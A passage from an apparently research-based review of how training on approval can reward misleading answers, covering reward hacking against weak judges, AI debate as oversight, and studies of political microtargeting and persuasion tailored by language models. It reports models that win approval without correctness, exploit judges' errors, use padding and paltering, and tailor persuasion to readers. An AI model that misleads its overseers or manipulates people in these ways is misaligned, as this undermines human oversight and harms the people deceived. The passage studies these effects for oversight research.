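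That last comparison is weak because the earlier judges could rely on quotations that a program had checked against the text, or hear an opposing argument, while these reward models had no safeguard against invented evidence. The experiment is still useful as a study of weak supervision, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF makes people approve of falsehoods. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

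### Approval from judges who cannot check

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that approval departs from truth when the judge cannot check the answer. In the equation for approval, a reward model without the passage has almost no information about correctness (T), so it can reward little except shared appeal (S). In the worked example, selecting the best of 16 answers on S alone would raise approval by 1.41 and leave correctness unchanged. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reading task. When the reward model had the passage, it could also reward correctness, and accuracy rose.

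The human judges were in only a somewhat better position. They had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They could look up a quotation or two, but a well-chosen quotation can support a wrong answer.

In programming, a judge may be able to check only some of a program's behaviour. Passing the two easiest tests is some evidence that a program is correct, but it doesn't show whether the program handles difficult inputs. Training on those tests therefore doesn't reward a model for getting difficult inputs right, and judges who write simple tests of their own will miss the same errors. Paid raters who have a few minutes and no duty to verify facts are in a similar position, as are users who ask about subjects they don't know.

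A judge can have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. Missing text cannot explain this decline, because the judge received the whole problem and the model's written solution. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors faster. The experiment used no human judges, so it doesn't show when they would start to fail.

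Training can also make answers more misleading without outright errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Adding an opposing argument

If judges can't find the faults in an answer, an opponent might point them out. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. The single adviser is closer to ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the model's answer.

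Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and a single adviser on questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Only the debaters and advisers could read the story, but a program showed the judges which quotations came from it. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

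The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n selection, with another model rating how convincing each argument was. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was. Selection helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer, but it helped advisers more when they were arguing for the wrong one. So pressure to win approval can make judges more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues the other side.

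The evidence from people on this point is more limited. In a smaller experiment, human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, which fits the pattern, but they also answered different questions.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every mistaken human verdict. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to draw out key evidence omitted by an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. In 67% of the mistakes in debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Without checked quotations, AI judges of debates were less accurate, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily.

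Other studies with human judges have also mostly found that debate works better than a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared human and AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known topics in science and technology.

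| Study | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The exception is the older AI debaters, whom judges rated as worse than people at answering their opponents. The nine-point gap that Carro and colleagues found could be due to chance, because each method had only about a hundred judges. Better evidence is that debate judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of judges with a single adviser barely changed. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

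Having two sides debate doesn't stop rhetoric from swaying judges either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, used padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how judges took the rest. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure may somewhat overstate the effect of rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. They also did not test debates in which both sides used tricks. Judges were right more often when the correct side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

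Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use the tricks, which leaves open whether training would produce them. The mathematics experiment suggests that it can. Kenton and colleagues added a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. In early trials the critic's messages kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. With a limit of up to 150 words on each critique, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic, and stayed near that level as training continued. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without further training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

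### Which judges were misled

These experiments address whether a model's answers can win more approval without being more correct. They provide much less evidence on the separate question of whether a model could gain by tailoring its answers to particular raters.

Several studies measured how judges differ. Wen and colleagues compared each judge's error rate before and after RLHF to check whether a few gullible people had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Because the models had no information about individual judges, an effect on so many of them suggests that the answers appealed to judges in general. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study judges of varying ability.

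Judges also differed in skill. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, half the judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between people, although the average was 84%. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied more with a single adviser than with debate, mainly because some people were much easier to mislead when the adviser was wrong. They had chosen their 21 judges partly for agreeing with one another, so a more ordinary group would probably have varied more. Their task also left little room for personal opinions, because the questions were about unfamiliar science-fiction stories. Mistaken intuitions played a part in only 3% of errors with a single adviser and 5% of errors in debates.

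The study by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to the question because they recruited both 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. A single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among the mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics. The difference was sharpest when a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges then gave up the right answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. Each group was only about ten points from the overall rate of 51%, and these figures are rough because they come from 140 sessions.

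Even this does not measure how much an adviser could gain by knowing the judge. The mainstream judges were easier to mislead, but knowing that would benefit an adviser only if it had arguments that worked better on one group than on the other. Nobody gave the advisers such arguments. Carro and colleagues also recorded what their judges believed beforehand, but kept that information from the debaters.

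The one hint of judge-specific appeal comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that more selection of arguments improved accuracy less when one model selected the arguments and another judged the debate than when the same model did both. Some of what convinces one model evidently fails to convince another. People and models also differ in what convinces them, since two debaters that AI judges rated very differently produced nearly the same results with human judges.

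None of these studies compared arguments tailored to a particular human judge with arguments written for anyone, so their evidence that approval can rise without correctness is about what appeals to raters in general.

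## Do different people need different messages? Tests of political advertisements

Researchers have directly tested whether political advertisements work better when a campaign chooses them to suit each recipient. A few experiments compare an advertisement chosen for each person with the best single advertisement to show everybody. Most measure something else, such as how much advertisements affect people on average or how much their effects differ, and those results are easy to mistake for evidence about tailoring.

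### Average effects, better messages and changes of rank

The effect of message j on person i has four parts:

effect = μ + p_i + m_j + x_ij

Here μ is the average effect of all the messages on all the people, p_i is how much more person i responds to messages than the average person does, and m_j is how much better message j works than the average message. The last term, x_ij, is the extra effect of message j on person i that the other terms don't account for.

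The last two terms have counterparts in the equation for approval. A message with a high m_j works on people in general, like an answer with shared appeal (S), and x_ij corresponds to rater-specific appeal (G). A person with a high p_i is like a rater who gives every answer high marks, so their generosity doesn't change which answer wins.

Suppose a campaign has two messages and the electorate has two groups of equal size. The table gives each message's effect on support in percentage points.

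| | Message A on groups 1 and 2 | Message B on groups 1 and 2 | Average effect | Best single message for all | Best message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message is better | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One group responds more | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The ranking changes | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The ranking changes and effects cancel | 3 and −3 | −3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

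The first three rows have the same average effect, but the campaign gains by tailoring only in the third. In the first row, it should find the better message and show it to everybody. In the second, it might save money by advertising only to group 1, but it has no reason to show the groups different messages. The last row shows why a small average effect doesn't prove that tailoring is useless. Each message appears to have no effect because it wins over one group and puts off the other, but a campaign that knew which group each person was in could gain three points.

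Groups can react differently to a message without needing different messages. If message A moves group 1 by five points and group 2 by two, while message B moves each by one, A is the better choice for both. Tailoring helps only when the best message for some people isn't the best for others.

### How much responses vary between people

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, all with the same design, on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, the polling company YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 participants, for a total of 34,000. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch current campaign advertisements or, as a control, an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates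 on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote.

On average, an advertisement shifted ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the direction its makers wanted, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.020. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could easily be zero.

Democrats and Republicans responded about equally to the ads. The effect on candidate ratings was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans (standard error 0.035) and 0.023 points larger among independents than among Republicans (standard error 0.051). People in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the small average effects did not mask large differences between people.

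That conclusion is sound for differences that are large in absolute terms, but the data don't rule out differences that are large relative to the average effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Democrats and Republicans, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.03 to 0.10 points. At the top of that range, the gap would be twice the average effect.

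These comparisons also average over all the advertisements, so they mostly measure p_i. In the third row of the table, both groups respond equally on average but need different messages. To detect that, researchers have to compare individual advertisements within each group. Coppock and colleagues examined combinations of message, sender, context and recipient, and found very little evidence of large effects for any particular combination. But in weeks with 1,000 people and four experimental conditions, only about 250 people watched a given advertisement on its own. A group making up a third of them would have about 80 people, and the percentage of 80 people who favour a candidate has a standard error of more than five points, which is too large to detect an effect of one or two points.

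So much noise makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. Coppock and colleagues pointed out that if journals had published only the study's statistically significant results on candidate ratings, they would have published four, of which one was a large positive effect and three were negative. Theorists might then have explained why those advertisements succeeded or backfired with those audiences in those weeks, although the full set of results was consistent with every advertisement having the same small effect.

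Similarly, Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded that even large digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections probably make only modest differences to which groups turn out to vote. This, too, is mainly evidence about how groups respond to a whole campaign, so it helps a campaign decide whom to reach but not whether to show them different messages.

### How much messages differ from one another

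Measuring differences between advertisements takes far more people, and campaigns themselves have paid for the largest set of tests. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a commercial platform for testing advertisements. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because the researchers had the complete archive, nobody could have left out the disappointing results. (Four of the eight researchers worked for Swayable or had done so, and the company benefits if testing turns out to be valuable.)

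The researchers wanted to know how much the advertisements' true effects varied. The estimated effects vary more than the true effects because they also differ by chance. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the variance due to chance. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5 points.

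The table shows what Hewitt and colleagues found for voting intentions measured immediately after viewing. Down-ballot races are those below the presidency, such as elections to Congress. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that a campaign chooses among four advertisements (roughly the number in a typical experiment), that true effects follow a bell curve, and that the campaign learns them exactly. The best of four then beats the average by 1.03 standard deviations.

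| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected effect of the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |

So a campaign could make its advertising roughly 40% to 70% more effective by finding its best message, without any information about individual voters. In the terms used for raters, that gain comes entirely from shared appeal. The real gain is smaller because tests can't measure effects exactly, but it is still large enough to matter. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was to spend more than a tenth of the media budget on experiments.

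Coppock and colleagues had estimated a standard deviation of 2 points for voting intentions across their experiments, compared with 0.3 points for the presidential race in 2020. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier study had only 34,000 people in total, against more than 500,000 in the later one, and its tests could not rule out that all the advertisements had the same effect.

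Hewitt and colleagues examined whether a campaign could have identified the better advertisements without testing them. They gathered theories from academic research and campaign staff, and research assistants coded each advertisement for the relevant features. The theories concerned negative tone, new facts about candidates, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, testimonials, production quality, explicit requests for a vote and the identity of the speaker. None received more than limited support. Features that were associated with larger effects in the 2018 down-ballot races were not in the 2020 ones, and even the theories with some support explained very little of the variation in effects.

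*What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022), a doctoral thesis based on large online experiments about elections and policy issues, had reached similar conclusions. One message could be many times as effective as another with the same aim, but no theory that Hewitt tested reliably distinguished strong messages from weak ones. The changes in attitude also lasted, so the experiments are less likely to have measured only a passing reaction to the video.

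A model trained on approval doesn't need such a theory, because it can learn what people like from their ratings. But these results suggest that some of what it learns will apply only to particular subjects or occasions, and that a developer can't list the persuasive features in advance and penalise them.

### Choosing an advertisement for each person

Only an experiment that varies what different people see can measure the gain from tailoring. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues published the most informative one in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, and MIT News describes it in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

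To collect data for the targeting, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people in 2022 either basic information about a policy or one of many advertisements about it. One set of advertisements was about the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's proposed immigration reform, and another was about a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to identify the most persuasive advertisement overall and to train a machine-learning model to predict which one would work best on a person with given characteristics.

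More than 5,000 new people then took part in the test. Some received only the basic information. The others saw a random advertisement, the best single advertisement, or the one the model had selected for them using one to four characteristics, such as party, age, ideology or moral values. The test needed new people because the advertisement that scores highest among many usually does so partly by chance, and chance has a larger effect when a model picks a winner within each of several small groups. A new sample removes that advantage from both the targeted and the generic advertisements.

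Targeting by one characteristic was about 70% more effective than showing everybody the best single advertisement, but adding more characteristics brought no further gain. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, referring to targeting by more than one characteristic.

The advantage differed substantially between the two policies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in a summary of the paper, reports that the targeted messages on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. If the 70% figure combines the two policies, the gain on basic income must have been well below 70%.

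In a second experiment, the campaign could also choose which issues to raise with each person. According to the passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, the researchers found no evidence that this worked better than showing everyone one advertisement that had tested well on people in general. Tailoring the issues clearly worked better than broadcasting advertisements without any testing or targeting.

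The 70% is also a percentage of a small number, because political advertisements usually have small effects. A modest gain in percentage points can therefore look large next to the effect of the generic message. Applying the 70% to ratings of a chatbot's answers would require first converting both to a common scale.

The advantage was smaller in a study of household purchases. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* simulated policymakers giving each shopper whichever of three messages would do most to make them buy efficient light bulbs. Energy use fell by up to 5.7%, compared with 4.6% when everybody received the same message. Matching therefore increased the energy saving by about a quarter, even though the simulation assumed perfect matching.

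Other research finds that broad messages work well but doesn't test whether tailored ones would work better. In a survey reported by the LSE Impact Blog (2025), researchers randomly varied the features of messages about climate policy and recorded how a representative sample of British adults responded. They concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with appeals that most people like, and need not emphasise different things to different people. This result shows a large m_j for some messages, but it puts no upper limit on x_ij.

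### Why finer targeting is hard to exploit

People with different ages, values and ideologies surely react differently, but these characteristics added nothing in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues. One likely reason is that each further division of the audience leaves fewer people in each group, which makes it harder to learn what that group prefers.

Suppose a campaign tests four advertisements whose overall effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the down-ballot races of 2020. The electorate is split into two halves, for example by party. Each advertisement's effect is above its overall effect in one half and below it by the same amount in the other. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a figure chosen for illustration. If the campaign knew all the true effects, showing everybody the best advertisement would gain 0.51 points over showing a random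 one, and showing each half its own best advertisement would gain 0.60.

A real campaign has to estimate these effects. If about half of an advertisement's n viewers support the candidate, the standard error of that percentage is 50/√n points, which comes to 0.8 for 4,000 viewers. When the true effects of k advertisements have standard deviation τ and the estimates have standard error s, choosing the advertisement with the highest estimate gains on average

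E(k) × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

The same rule gave the rise in correctness when a reward model selects on a mixture of correctness and something unrelated to it. Here the unrelated part is sampling error.

The next table applies the rule to three strategies. The first shows everybody the advertisement with the best overall estimate. The second chooses an advertisement for each half of the viewers. It estimates each advertisement's overall effect from all its viewers and adjusts for the difference between the halves only as far as the data justify. The third divides viewers into eight groups, by party and two other traits that make no difference to the advertisements' effects, and uses each group's results without adjustment.

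| Viewers per advertisement | Best for everybody | Two halves, with care | Eight groups, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 40,000 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 400,000 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With 4,000 viewers per advertisement, careful tailoring adds 0.02 points, about a quarter of what it would add with perfect knowledge. Crude tailoring to eight groups loses nearly half of what the campaign would have gained from the generic strategy, which ignores differences between groups, because in most groups the advertisement that tests best does so by luck. Even with 40,000 viewers, crude tailoring does worse than the generic strategy.

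There are two possible reasons why using extra characteristics didn't help. People's preferences may vary mostly with one characteristic, or the others may matter too little for their effects to show up in data from 23,000 people. Modern machine-learning methods avoid the crudest mistakes, but no method can recover differences that the data are too noisy to show. The practical result for a campaign is the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, a model with far more data would have more to gain from using the extra characteristics.

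### An attempt to learn the best match from a small sample

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reported a much larger effect from much less data. On 28 October 2020, days before the presidential election, people in an online survey watched one of five real advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The first 1,416 valid respondents saw one at random. Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict opinions of Biden from the advertisement and nine characteristics of the viewer. The next 845 respondents each saw the advertisement that the model predicted would hurt Biden most.

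Targeting had no significant effect on respondents overall, or on Democrats or Republicans separately. But among 586 people who belonged to neither party and had not yet voted, it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. In 2020 Biden won Arizona by 0.3 points, and 35.1% of its voters had no party registration. Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that a 7.1-point shift among these voters would have been enough to change the result.

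The estimate is doubtful for several reasons. Respondents were assigned to the targeted group by when they took the survey, not at random. This is probably a minor problem, because the switch took less than an hour and checks found no systematic difference between the groups. A bigger problem is that only two of nine comparisons (three outcomes in each of three groups of voters) were significant, and both results are sensitive to how the outcomes are measured or analyzed. When the analysis included people who had already voted, the increase in dislike fell to 5.4 points and lost significance under other ways of measuring it. The effect on voting also lost significance under a different statistical model.

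The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. With five advertisements to choose from, even perfect targeting gains only 1.16 standard deviations over a random choice. To produce 7.1 points, the effects of different advertisements on the same unaligned voter would need a standard deviation of about 6 points. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of overall effects in that year's presidential race at 0.3 points. Effects on a single unaligned voter may well vary more than overall effects do, but twenty times as much seems implausible. The result was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, so the data are also compatible with an effect close to zero.

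Even a reliable estimate would not show how much tailoring adds, because the comparison was with a random advertisement instead of the best one. Jacobs-Harukawa addressed this partly by reweighting the results as if each advertisement had gone to an equal number of people, and attributed 98% of the gain to better matching. The gain therefore probably didn't come from simply showing a strong advertisement more often. But the reweighting doesn't show how targeting would have compared with showing everybody the strongest advertisement. The model did predict different winners for different people, but with fewer than 300 viewers per advertisement, a random forest would do so even if everybody responded in the same way.

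Jacobs-Harukawa argues that the findings may not contradict the earlier evidence of uniform effects, because Coppock and colleagues tested few characteristics of the recipients. Their experiments could indeed have missed differences related to other characteristics. Advertisements about a less familiar candidate might also vary more in their effects. In research by Broockman and Kalla that Jacobs-Harukawa cites, messages about Donald Trump all had similarly small effects, while those about Biden varied widely. But this is also variation between messages rather than between recipients, so a campaign could exploit it by showing everybody the best message.

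### Theory and intuition as substitutes for data

A campaign would need less data if it knew in advance what each group wanted to hear. Some experiments suggest that this is possible. Jacobs-Harukawa describes a study in which Zarouali and colleagues used an algorithm to label people as introverts or extroverts and found that advertisements matching the label had a stronger effect. A related technique, moral reframing, presents a policy in terms of the audience's values, such as loyalty for conservatives.

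When Hewitt tested claims of this kind on several issues, the predicted differences between groups did not appear reliably. A technique that suits an audience on one issue may fail with the same audience on another. A single successful experiment is therefore weak evidence that the theory is a good general guide to tailoring messages.

Intuition is unlikely to do better. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford suggests that campaign staff, who tend to be young, progressive and very interested in politics, mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. People find it hard to discount their own reaction when they imagine someone else's.

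Without a dependable theory, tailoring messages requires feedback, and political campaigns get little of it. Rand told MIT News that a company advertising products on Facebook can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely learns whose mind it has changed. Training on approval is closer to selling products, since every comparison records which response the rater chose.

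Training data also contain more judgements from each person. A campaign experiment usually gets one response from each of thousands of people, so researchers can learn only about groups. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, an average of more than 800 prompts each. That would be enough for a reward model to learn a good deal about one person's tastes, if it could identify whose judgements it was predicting.

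## Messages that language models tailor to the reader

A campaign with five advertisements can only show each voter the best of the five, which may not suit that voter well. A language model can write a new message for every reader in seconds, at almost no cost. It may also need less test data, because its training text contains a lot about what groups such as older religious conservatives tend to care about. If tailored advertising was limited by having too few messages and too little data, language models ought to do better.

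Researchers have mostly tested tailoring by giving an existing model facts about a person and asking it to write something that will persuade them, rather than by training a model on whether its messages change people's minds. Some experiments find no benefit from tailoring, while others repeatedly find one. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared the tailored message with and how they measured persuasion.

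### Tests against a good generic message

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recruited 8,587 Americans online and asked each for ten personal facts, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a new message of about 200 words on one of four issues for each person outside the control group, which read nothing. Some messages were tailored to between one and nine of the reader's own characteristics, some were tailored to characteristics the reader did not have, and some were generic, written with no information about the reader. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

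The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised support for the position, compared with the control group. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
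| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Generic messages did significantly better than correctly tailored ones on China and NATO, and tailoring produced no significant gain on any issue. (Support for renewable energy was already so high that no message did much.) Generic messages did 1.4 points better on average, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. The same figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the gain from tailoring. That interval excludes 4.3 points, which would have been a 70% gain like the one Tappin and colleagues found when they selected advertisements by one characteristic.

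Including more characteristics in the prompt did not help either. Each extra one added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and none was more useful than the others.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, in experiments on immigration (1,862 people) and on controversial topics in schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against the view each person had expressed beforehand. In each experiment, a little over 300 people read a generic message, and about as many read one that GPT-4 wrote with access to their demographic details, party and ideology. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with the model. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear gain from conversation either.

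This experiment could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between methods. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, a 70% gain from tailoring would add 2.1 points, which the experiment should have detected. A 25% gain would add only 0.75 points, which it probably would not have detected.

The null results may be partly due to shallow tailoring. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for generic and tailored messages largely overlapped, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the argument. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may not depend on the audience. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or treat everyone in a group as holding its most common opinion and so write messages that readers find stereotyped. They tested one model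 with one style of prompt, and regard their result as a lower limit on what tailoring by language models can achieve.

### The case for tailoring

The strongest evidence that tailoring works is that its effects recur across products, political causes and personality traits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that an OpenAI model had written from one-line prompts. One advertisement in a pair might be for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". A person one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted version. The figure was 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people. The researchers found similar effects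 for openness to experience (an interest in new ideas and activities) and for climate appeals based on loyalty or fairness, but not for advertisements tailored to agreeableness.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked two language models to rewrite real Facebook political advertisements for people high or low in openness. About 800 people rated the versions by each model. People gave ChatGPT's versions higher ratings when the advertisements matched their own openness. The effect was smaller for the older GPT-3's versions and narrowly missed significance. Simchon and colleagues also cite a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching messages to people's motives had a positive effect on average, with a correlation of 0.17.

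Warnings do little to reduce the advantage of tailored messages. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 1,767 people from the top or bottom 30% for openness. On a five-point scale, participants rated advertisements that matched their openness 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than others. A popup warning that an advertisement seemed tailored to them lowered its rating by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. A language model had scored these existing Facebook advertisements for openness but had not written them, so the experiments test the effect of matching but not a model's ability to write. Matz and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they told people that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities.

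The best evidence on changes of opinion comes from live debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, each arguing for a randomly assigned side. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in half the conditions the opponent was given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The same information did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

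### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

The table compares the experiments on the points that seem to matter most. For Matz and colleagues, it covers only the first three of their four sets of studies.

| Experiment | Information about the reader | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic and false messages | Opinion | No gain over generic |
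| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Opinion | No clear gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and party | Human, or GPT-4 without the information | Opinion | Gain over humans; uncertain over GPT-4 |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, values, ideology | Messages for other kinds of people | Mostly ratings | Gain |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched messages | Ratings | Small gain with ChatGPT |
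| Carrella and colleagues | Openness | Mismatched messages | Ratings | Gain |

The clearest positive results compare a message matched to the reader with one matched to somebody else. That comparison shows whether people respond differently to different messages, but not whether tailoring works better than the realistic alternative. A campaign, or a model seeking approval, that didn't tailor its messages would use the best one it had for everyone. In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages raised support by 5.62 points and falsely tailored ones by 0.96, but the generic message raised it by 8.37.

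Carrella and colleagues call their comparison advertisements "non-targeted", but in practice these were mismatched, because every participant was near one end of the openness scale and the comparison advertisements leaned toward the other. Matz and colleagues included a generic comparison only in their last study, which they present as further evidence for tailoring. They had ChatGPT write advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike shoes based on each person's most distinctive trait, and compared these with generic ones. However, their prompt for the generic Rome advertisement was only "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", whereas Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect.

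The debate experiment does have a suitable generic comparison, since some people debated GPT-4 when it had no personal information about them. The 81.2% figure instead combines two changes, from a human opponent to GPT-4 and from no personal information to some. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9% over human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

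The article originally described this gain as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, with a P value of 0.07. If a participant has a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating GPT-4 without the information, the best estimate of that chance with the information is 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. This is the most encouraging result for tailoring among the tests that measured opinion, but it is also compatible with no gain, because each combination of opponent and information had only 150 debates.

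*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, but doesn't mention that this persuader was human. Its researchers tailored the messages from every model they tested, so their experiment can't show what tailoring added.

### When tailoring weakens a message

Tailoring can also make a message worse. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese about smartwatches and flu vaccines for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Participants compared the high and low versions of each message, and their traits predicted which they preferred in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. The smartwatch advertisement for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and neglected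 what it could do, while the version for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments. Tailoring the advertisement to one kind of buyer had displaced arguments that would appeal to most buyers.

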